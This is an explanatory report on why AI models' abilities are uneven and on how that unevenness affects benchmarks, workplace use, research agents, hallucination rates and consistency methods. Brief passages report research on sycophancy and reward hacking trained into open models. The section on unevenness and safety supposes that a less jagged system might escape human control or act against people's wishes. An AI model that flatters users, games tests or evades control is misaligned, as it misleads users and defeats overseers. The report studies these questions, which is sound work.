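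### Training where a computer can check the answers

Karpathy attributes the peaks in models' ability to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says this training leads models to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth between strategies. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that models improve less in areas such as writing and consulting because these have no clear measure of success.

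In its strongest form, this explanation predicts that training on checked mathematics mainly improves mathematics and similar skills, and that training on conversation does little for them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how such gains spread. They gave copies of one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the same amount of training but varied the questions and the reward. Some copies earned points for matching a known answer, while others earned them from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses.

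| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

The model improved at mathematics almost as much from practicing conversation as from practicing mathematics problems with checked answers. Practicing those problems also improved its conversation a great deal, though much less than practicing conversation did. The pattern was similar in a model with twice as many weights.

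The mathematical gain may have come from a reward model that had learned to prefer correct reasoning. Another possible explanation is that this short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining. This second explanation fits the finding that a thousand conversation questions were enough to produce most of the gain.

These results count against the strongest form of the explanation but don't refute it for frontier models. Yin and colleagues used 5,000 questions per run and did not let the models reason at length. On the hardest competition problems, training with checked answers raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, while conversation training raised it to 11.7%. Developers train on far more problems, so this small advantage could grow.

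Rewarding only the final answer might also leave models better at solving math problems than at spotting faulty reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to grade solutions that had the right answer but faulty reasoning. The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but when grading, Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4% of the faulty solutions and GPT-5 only 51.6%. People solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and caught 74.5% of the faulty solutions, a much smaller drop.

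In one example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student wrote that a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" required 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation they had never written.

Models grading a solution often solved the problem first and, if the answers matched, overlooked or excused flaws in the reasoning. In four open models, Sun and colleagues replaced the internal numbers produced by a correct final answer with those from a wrong one. This often reversed the grade, so the final answer was influencing it.

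Sun and colleagues attribute this weakness to training that rewards final answers rather than reasoning. This is plausible, but their experiment did not vary the training. Models trained specifically to judge individual steps failed in a similar way, so rewarding final answers can't be the only cause. Some of the faults were also debatable. The models did worst on solutions that merely skipped an essential step, and people were close to chance on those solutions too.

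### Skills that compete for updates

Training changes a limited number of weights a limited number of times, so improving one skill may come at the expense of another. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this idea into a mathematical theory. Its central quantity is each skill's share of a training update:

share of skill i = effect of the update on skill i / total effect on all skills

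Each effect counts as a positive number, and the shares add up to 1. If an update would change algebra by 6 points, programming by 3 and clock reading by 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Shu and Wei argue that if the shares stay uneven for long, the final abilities will be uneven too. With a fixed number of updates, a larger share for algebra leaves less for clock reading, unless the two skills overlap enough that progress in one also helps the other.

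The first of these claims is close to true by definition. The formula bases each skill's share on how much the update changes that skill, so saying that algebra gets most of the share nearly amounts to saying that it changes most. The shares also depend on how each skill is scored. Scoring clock reading out of 1,000 instead of 100 would multiply its effect by ten without changing the training.

The theory makes three predictions. The shares measured early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does. Making a model larger without broadening its training should leave it jagged. Adding a training goal for a neglected skill should revive that skill. Shu and Wei's paper is mainly theoretical and does not test these predictions.

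The experiment by Yin and colleagues partly tests this and found more cooperation than competition. Training on an equal mixture of mathematics and conversation preserved nearly all the gains in both. Training in stages did produce competition. After conversation training, a second stage of mathematics training with checked answers raised the mathematics score from 79.2% to 80.4% but lowered one of the two conversation scores from 61.2% to 52.2%.

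Tsiokos's networks lost an exact skill after one update, but the loss depended heavily on the update's size. When Tsiokos made the updates ten times smaller, the networks still got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 of the 1,555 sequences right. Tsiokos does not claim to have shown that the two skills were in conflict, though the loss after one update looks like the most severe form of competition between them.

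### Why one version of a question fails

In Humanity's First Exam, the best models tended to fail the same versions of easy questions every time while solving close variants. Neither checked answers nor competition for updates explains this well, because both act on whole skills, such as counting or arithmetic, and so would make a model weak at all four versions of a counting question. Treating every version as a separate skill would make the explanation fit any result.

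An error that looks like a fixed gap in a model's ability can come from two competing surface cues, one much stronger than the other. In the study by Li and colleagues, the answer is "walk" when a score is above zero and "drive" when it is below, so a small change in wording can change the answer. Asking again may not help, because the same answer can remain much more likely. The six models that recommended walking had average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. If a model samples its answers according to their probabilities, it answers "walk" about 90% of the time at a score of 2.2, and "drive" about once in a million tries at 13.8.

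The networks' misreadings of Tsiokos's boards near the cutoffs show a similar effect. Sums of 12 and 13 are almost the same but require different answers, and the networks did not place the dividing line exactly. Coverage may still explain both results, since training examples determine how strong a cue becomes and where a network draws a line. But it is hard to use coverage to predict which version will fail unless someone can count the examples.

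The design of the network may also matter. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes some sensitivity to word order to a rule built into most language models that lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. This may help explain why the riddle about Alice became easier or harder depending on whether it listed brothers or sisters first. If so, more training data might reduce the effect without removing its source.

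### Why mathematics is so strong

Surface cues are a poor explanation for why models can prove theorems but misjudge a trip to the car wash. Mathematics problems contain misleading cues too, and the best models usually get past them. Training with checked answers is a much better explanation, because it gives a model a huge amount of practice at catching its own false starts.

But being easy to check can't be enough to make a task easy for models. A computer can check the time on a clock as easily as the answer to a sum, yet models that did well at competition mathematics in 2025 could hardly read clocks. Models capable of complex reasoning also struggle with multiplication, which is just as easy to check. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research on the reasons and points to the need to store partial results for later use.

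A model's strengths probably depend on which checkable tasks developers choose to train it on, and on whether it succeeds often enough at first to learn from its rewards. If so, checked answers and training coverage are parts of the same explanation. Models improved sharply at reading charts and following lines during 2026, which would fit this explanation if developers added such tasks to their training. Developers have not published enough detail to tell, and better image processing could also have produced the improvements.

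Gaps in training data may also explain the everyday failures. People seldom write down that a car must be present for a car wash, because everyone knows it. Such facts may be scarce in text, much as nearly solved boards were scarce in Bhatia's data, because the process that produced the examples rarely produced easy ones. This is a guess about frontier models, though the numbers are known for the puzzle network.

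### What carries over to frontier models

The evidence for the four explanations comes from very different kinds of models.

| Explanation | Measured in small or open models | Evidence from frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A puzzle network failed where examples were rare | Confusion of new games with familiar ones |
| Surface cues | Distance shifted the answers of seven open models | Errors on paired questions |
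| Checked answers | Gains spread between mathematics and conversation | Strength in checkable subjects, weak grading of reasoning |
| Competing updates | Small losses when training came in stages | No direct test |

Only the surface-cue explanation has support from experiments that changed the suspected cause in closed commercial models. Testers can do this by editing a question, without access to the training. The other three explanations concern how a model learned, and outsiders can't rerun the training. They can only examine the finished model, where several causes would produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

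Model size could also change the answer. Bhatia's network was trained only on scrambled puzzles, while a frontier model's training data probably included instructions for the 15 puzzle, and the model can write a program to solve it. A gap that makes the small network fail may therefore be harmless in the large one. But frontier models also learn far more skills at once than the models in these experiments, so there are more chances for one skill to interfere with another.

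A developer could test the explanations directly by training two copies of a large model with one difference, such as whether they practice reading clocks with checked answers. If the practice improved only clock reading, coverage would be the better explanation. If it also improved other visual tasks and left mathematics intact, the skills would have more in common than the theory of competing updates suggests.

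## Field studies and economic models of unreliability

Suppose a company can choose between two AI systems that each get 4.8% of a benchmark's questions wrong. The first has the same error rate on every task. The second gets 2% of letters and 30% of contract summaries wrong, and the benchmark has nine letters for every summary. If the company's own work is 40% letters and 60% summaries, the first system will still be wrong 4.8% of the time, but the second will be wrong 18.8% of the time.

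Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, analyzes this problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). A benchmark tests one mix of tasks, while every organization has its own mix. For error rates, the difference between actual use and the benchmark is a sum over the tasks:

difference = Σ (use shareᵢ − benchmark shareᵢ) × error rateᵢ

| Task | Error rate | Benchmark share | Use share | Contribution |
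|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2% | 90% | 40% | −1 point |
| Contract summaries | 30% | 10% | 60% | +15 points |

The contributions add up to 14 points, the difference between 18.8% and 4.8%. For the first system they cancel out, because its error rate is the same for both tasks and each set of shares adds up to 100%.

According to Gans, the loss in use exceeds the loss on the benchmark when the tasks an organization uses most are the ones the system handles worst. In the calculation above, the weak task only has to be more common than it is on the benchmark, even if it isn't the most common task. With 80% letters and 20% summaries, the error rate is already 7.6%. A company that writes almost only letters would have a lower error rate than the benchmark.

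The mix of tasks also changes which improvements are worth paying for. Halving the error rate on summaries would improve the benchmark score by only 1.5 points but this company's results by 9 points. Gans therefore recommends that organizations examine their own tasks before they commit to a system, and that developers publish results by type of task so that customers can reweight them.

Reweighting works only for tasks that somebody has tested. According to *toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, GDPval has the best coverage of the benchmarks compared, with 47.8% of the activities that make up people's jobs, and all of them together cover 56.5%. A company would have to measure the error rates for the rest itself. Even a published error rate for contract summaries could hide large differences between kinds of contract, much as the best models solve three versions of an easy question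 and always miss the fourth.

### When users can't see the weak spots

Unevenness can be an advantage if users know where the system is weak, but it causes harm when they don't. A company that knew about the 30% error rate on summaries could have its staff write those and use the system only for letters, where the error rate is 2%. The company couldn't reduce errors this way with the system that is wrong 4.8% of the time on everything.

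An earlier version of the paper, Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), concentrates on this problem. It treats tasks as points along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answer at some points and has to estimate the answers in between. If a task lies at distance *a* from the nearest known point on one side and *b* on the other, the uncertainty of the estimate is:

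uncertainty = a × b / (a + b)

The uncertainty is 0.5 in the middle of a gap 2 units long, and it rises to 2 in the middle of a gap 8 units long.

Gans compares the known points to the pillars of a bridge, with planks between them that sag more over longer spans. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average weighted by distance walked is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If the same pillars were evenly spaced, both averages would be 5 meters.

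If the known points fall at random, the typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves the average gap, but this ratio stays the same. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise.

The model also puts a value on knowing where the weak spots are. The benefit of using the system for one task is:

benefit = 1 − uncertainty / q

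Here q is the amount of uncertainty the user can tolerate, which is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. A user who can't see the uncertainty has to use the system for every task or none, while a user who can see it hands over only the tasks with a positive benefit. By Gans's formulas, at the point where the first user gains nothing on average, the second gets about a third of the benefit of a system that is always right. Below that point, small improvements to the system don't benefit the first user, who still won't adopt it.

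The exact factor of two depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. Developers probably train AI systems most heavily on what people ask for, so users may encounter fewer long gaps than the economic model predicts, though people with unusual jobs may encounter more. Seeing the weak spots is an advantage even if tasks are spread unevenly.

### The consultants' experiment

The 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, which introduced the term "jagged technological frontier", showed how hidden weak spots affect skilled people. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within the model's ability, such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated the quality of their work more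 than 40% higher.

The researchers chose another task, a business case, because it lay outside the frontier. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but interview notes pointed to a different answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without it.

The researchers deliberately looked for a task that would mislead the model, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how often AI made consultants' work worse. It does show that professionals with a strong interest in getting the right answer didn't reliably notice when the model led them to a wrong one. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and today's best models might well solve the case.

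People may learn to be more careful with AI as they gain experience. TinyFish, a company newsletter, cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share of respondents who trusted the accuracy of AI fell from 40% to 29% in a year, while the share who used it rose to 84%. They complained most often about answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Experience with such errors would explain the fall in trust, but so would an influx of more skeptical users. A general loss of trust also doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong.

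### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely by type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

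| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

These differences produce the exposure effect that Gans describes. If a researcher gives the agents nine monitoring jobs for every job on serving code, they will complete about 74% of the total. With the proportions reversed, they will complete about 30%.

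Broader categories make the agents look less uneven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, a range of 26 points compared with 54 in the table above. Developers who publish results by task type therefore need fairly narrow types, or the averages will again hide the tasks the agents do poorly.

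The figures cover only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give the agents, which aren't a random sample. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose. Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate without any change in ability. But researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder tasks, which lowers the rate. Some types of task may be shorter than others, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of task type.

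Agents that fail more than half the time can still be very useful. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Part of the reason is that failed work costs little if someone can recognize it quickly. If checking always catches a failure, the time a researcher saves on average is:

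time saved = success rate × length of the task − time spent checking

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate and a 20-minute check, the expected time saved is 63 minutes. With a 25% success rate, it is 25 minutes. If the check takes an hour, the 46% rate saves 23 minutes and the 25% rate loses 15. TechRadar reports that the agents' work can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so checking time may matter as much as the success rate.

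### Errors over many steps

Agents take many steps to complete a task, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose an agent prepares a financial report in 50 steps, each of which uses the result of the step before. If every step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the report has about a 61% chance of being right (0.99⁵⁰).

Checking can prevent most of this loss. If a checker reviews the work after every ten steps, the agent only has to redo the blocks of ten that contain a mistake. Each block is correct 90% of the time, so few need repeating.

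| Checking | Chance of a correct report | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 50 |
| Once at the end, catching every mistake | 100% | 83 |
| Every ten steps, catching every mistake | 100% | 55 |
| Every ten steps, catching nine bad blocks in ten | 95% | 55 |

Frequent checks take much less work overall than a single check at the end because the agent has less to redo. Even a checker that misses one bad block in ten raises the chance of a correct report from 61% to 95%.

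But the check has to come before the mistake does any damage. An accountant can correct a wrong total in a draft, but may not be able to recover a payment the agent has already sent. The checker also has to be able to detect the mistake. In mathematics, Lean catches an invalid step even if the model that wrote it judged it valid. Claude's check of its own maze route in ActiveVision failed because Claude misjudged the same picture twice.

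The agent must also have a real chance of getting the work right when it redoes it. It does if the error was an occasional slip, but if the error comes from a fixed gap in its ability, the checker will keep rejecting the block until a person takes over. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurement, the model answered 62.5% of the questions on a data-analysis test correctly in all five attempts. If its errors were independent slips, its accuracy on each attempt would be 91%, and a second try would correct most of them. If they all came from fixed gaps, its accuracy would be 62.5%, and a second try would correct none.

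OpenAI's figures for its agents suggest that errors in real work don't accumulate as simply as in the example. If agents made mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work and never recovered from them, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. Agents that succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours would then succeed on about 21% of tasks of four to eight hours, but the measured rate was 35%. The same calculation for March gives about 5%, but the measured rate was 13%.

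One explanation is that agents find and correct some of their own mistakes. Another is that success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. If agents almost always succeed at some kinds of work and almost never at others, longer tasks of the first kind will still mostly succeed. Researchers may also be more selective about which long tasks they give to agents. OpenAI's averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but all three make it risky to predict an agent's success on a long job by multiplying together its success rates on the individual steps.

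### Guessing instead of declining

When a model doesn't know a fact, it can warn the user by saying so. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures how often models do this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer a question or decline to answer. The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate from the questions the model did not get right:

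hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate shows how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong. The last two columns of the table show the difference for an imaginary set of 100 questions where every model answers 60 correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are right |
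|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 97% |

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article on its release, and the company published the other rates in late October. The models actually differ in how many questions they answer correctly. Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more right than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a user of Astra gets many correct answers along with many confident wrong ones. This may suit someone who can check each answer quickly, but it is dangerous for someone who can't.

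Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall index, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores declined questions. The scale runs from −100 to 100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Carbon had the highest score at its release, with 54. That score and a hallucination rate of 11% imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and declined the rest. Its hallucination rate is low because it declined most of the questions it didn't get right.

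Guessing has fallen in some models, too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 59%, but on a revised version of the test, so the newer model may not guess more.

In Gans's terms, a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information gives users part of the map of its weak spots, but only the part it can detect. When models misread a clock or told people to walk to the car wash, their answers usually included no warning that they might be wrong, so a low hallucination rate on factual questions is limited evidence that a model would flag other kinds of error.

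### Unevenness and safety

Averages can also mislead people judging how dangerous a system is. Morris and colleagues picture general ability as a floor with spikes rising above it, and argue that someone who tracks only the floor may not anticipate a spike.

If a system scores −0.3 on nine skills and +2.7 on a tenth, measured in standard deviations from the human average, its average score is zero, the same as the average person's. But only about one person in 300 would be as good at the tenth skill, which might be breaking into computer networks. With the signs reversed, the system would be slightly better than the average person at nine skills and far worse at the tenth, which might be noticing that an instruction will have terrible consequences. A system with a good average can still fail very badly or have a dangerous strength.

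Both can occur in the same system. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend. The system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely, so it might pursue a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences.

The leading AI companies' safety policies already include tests for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Morris and colleagues propose also tracking the floor. Planning an attack takes several skills at once, including reasoning, programming and knowledge of the subject, so a rising floor may be an early sign that a system could carry out the whole plan.

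The same reasoning suggests that jaggedness can make a system safer in one respect. A very uneven system may need people to do the parts of a task it can't, which gives them chances to notice a problem and stop it. A system without these gaps might escape human control more easily. So making AI less jagged could reduce accidents while increasing the risk that a system succeeds in acting against people's wishes. Morris and colleagues present this as their own view, not as Google DeepMind's policy, and call for research on how jaggedness relates to actual risks.

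Weaknesses are a poor safeguard because they can disappear without new training. Many of Claude Fable 5's failures in ActiveVision disappeared once it could run image-processing programs. Someone with bad intentions could also supply the missing skill themselves. A profile of a system's abilities can include only the skills that someone thought to test. Gans says in The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) that with jagged AI, "the problems can come from anywhere".

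### Taste and judgment

Mollick came to think that simple errors are no longer the problem after giving Claude Fable 5.2 large projects. He describes one of them in One Useful Thing. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works. Mollick thought this would have taken people months. He checked the work himself and with other AI systems and found no major errors.

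Mollick did find other kinds of problems. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own. He wasn't sure whether the model's taste or his own instructions had caused the problems.

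Other heavy users describe something similar. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. According to Infobae, some OpenAI researchers said their agents lack "research taste" and produce careless work that needs close review. These are opinions, but they fit the controlled test in which the newest models did no better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals.

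The data suggest that simple errors still occur. Fable 5.2 itself failed to answer every version consistently in about a quarter of the question families in Humanity's First Exam. Mollick may have seen so few simple errors partly because, on the Auden site, the model had separate agents criticize every word and compare its claims with the sources. Such checks can catch a wrong date before anyone sees the page, but errors of taste are more likely to reach the user because no source can show that a page is joyless. Judgment may well be the more important gap now for an expert who reviews the work, but simple errors still matter for a company that lets a model run without checks.

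Choosing which ideas to pursue also takes judgment, and OpenAI's researchers reported a small change in how much AI contributed to their ideas. They credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts are a few people's recollections of joint work, where it is hard to say who contributed what. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

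## Experiments in making models consistent

Checking an agent's work takes people's time, so researchers have also tried to make the models themselves more reliable. They take a majority vote over several of a model's answers, train it to give the same answer to different versions of a question, give it tools, or train it to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Any of these methods might improve a model on the questions used to develop the method without improving it on closely related ones, so the more useful experiments also test the model on unfamiliar questions.

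### Voting over repeated answers

To hold a vote, a program asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. Suppose it asks five times, and each answer has the same independent chance p of being right. The chance that at least three are right is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
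| 90% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

Voting removes random slips on questions the model usually gets right. On questions it usually gets wrong, voting makes the error more certain.

The lower rows assume that the right answer needs an outright majority to win. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model with 30% accuracy can still win a vote if its wrong answers are all different. With five votes, two right answers are then enough, which raises the chance of success from 16.3% to 47%. Scattered errors help explain why, in an early experiment, voting among 40 answers raised a Google model's score on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a formula in which the benefit of voting falls to zero when all the attempts make the same errors.

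In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because accuracy on a few questions increased by as much as 70 percentage points.

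Agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether the majority answer could be trusted. Even on the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Qwen's confidence didn't help either. When one of its answers differed from the majority, it had typically still given that answer a probability hundreds of millions of times higher than the next option.

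These are small models that answer without long reasoning. To see what reasoning changes, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off, using the same weights. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to a question are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the answer *a*. If four wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on mathematics problems. The models made fewer errors with reasoning, but the remaining errors were harder to outvote.

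Across eight models, a vote over eight answers still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on those mathematics problems, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving confident answers more weight, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, but none reliably beat a plain vote.

Asking different models is one way to get more independent votes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, using 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Part of that gap comes from giving weak models an equal vote, but more of it comes from shared errors. The average model was right about 75% of the time, and 15 models with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time if their errors were independent.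 At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't identify which one.

Rewording a question would probably help more than repeating it on Google's test of easy questions, where the best models seemed mostly to fail the same questions every time. If a model answers three wordings of a question correctly but always fails on a fourth, a majority vote across the four gives the right answer.

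### Training on altered questions

Consistency training builds the results of such votes into the weights. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, describe a version that doesn't need an answer key:

1. Write the same question in 4 to 15 ways and record the model's answer to each.
2. If more than half the answers agree, treat that answer as correct. Otherwise, skip the question.
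3. Adjust the weights to make the majority answer more likely for every wording.
4. Pull the probabilities for the remaining wordings toward those for the wordings where the model was most confident in the majority answer.

The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights on each of 11 sets of language questions. On average, the chance that two wordings of a question got the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. The model's F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, rose from 47.5 to 56.5 out of 100.

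The model also generally did better on wordings that Hejabi and colleagues kept out of training and used only for the test. They then trained models on one set of questions and tested them on the other sets, and F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations. All the sets contained English questions with a fixed list of possible answers, so this is transfer between fairly similar tasks.

Majority answers are unreliable where the model is weak. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10. Training for agreement alone can have much worse results. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer "Yes" to every question about medical images, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. The remedy was to reward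 correct answers as well.

Consistency training can also strengthen a model's faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained faults into open models and applied seven consistency methods. One fault was sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who wrongly says that 8 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, and it usually made it worse. But it usually reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

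Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to agree removes faults that come and go but strengthens stable ones, as one would also expect from the arithmetic of voting. Their further experiments complicate this account, because training the models on their own answers without selecting for agreement produced much of the reduction in unstable faults.

An answer key prevents a wrong majority from becoming the target. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, used one to train models against misleading details, with a single model in two roles:

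1. The model tries a mathematics problem eight times.
2. Under a different instruction, it writes two plausible but misleading hints for the problem.
3. It tries the problem eight more times with each hint.
4. Training rewards a hint for lowering the success rate, and rewards an attempt for reaching the right answer.

As the model learns to resist its old hints, it has to write better ones. The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

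| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven mathematics tests | 47.8% | 58.0% |
| Score on altered mathematics problems | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Points lost to distractions, general knowledge | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Points lost to distractions, elementary science | 19.0 | 16.2 |
| Points lost to irrelevant details, school mathematics | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same computing budget raised the average on the seven tests only to 52.1% or 53.7%, depending on the method. The resistance to distractions carried over to general knowledge, which the model had not practiced, and halved the points it lost there. It carried over much less to elementary science. It didn't help at all with irrelevant details in school mathematics, like the one in the problem about Oliver's kiwis, but the model was already losing few points to them.

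*AbstRaL* (2025) trains small models to set up a problem in general terms before using its numbers. To find the cost of several identical tickets, for example, a model would write "number × price" and leave the calculation to a program. The method almost eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by changing a question's numbers and greatly reduced the drop caused by adding distracting conditions. Because a formula works for any set of numbers, this comes closer to fixing errors across a whole family of questions than practicing individual variants does, though the model still has to choose the right formula.

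### Tools and checkers

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) separates calculation errors, which a calculator can correct, from planning errors, which it can't. In its puzzle, the player has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model often miscalculated with either three or four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) describes a small experiment testing whether writing code makes a model less sensitive to changed names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,000 pairs of school mathematics problems in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing one program, and by writing and running a program step by step.

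| Method | Original problems | Changed problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 points |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 points |
| Step-by-step program | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 points |

The methods did not differ significantly in how many problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model could already do the arithmetic, so code helped it little.

A program can preserve a mistake, as happened in one of the problems. Mike has three pen pals, writes each of them two five-page letters a week, and takes six minutes per page, so he writes for three hours a week. The step-by-step method gave six hours in all eight attempts at the original problem, while the other two methods were right every time. The model had apparently also counted the letters Mike received, and the program calculated correctly from that assumption.

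Tools help more when they do something the model does badly. Claude Fable 5 solved 3 ActiveVision items without image-processing programs and 43 with them. But the model has to recognize that it needs the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that a calculator corrected some wrong answers for every model tested, but that GPT-5.5 and several others often didn't use it when it would have helped. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when models used tools with whether they could answer unaided. Depending on the model, the decision whether to use a tool was wrong for 26.5% to 54% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones.

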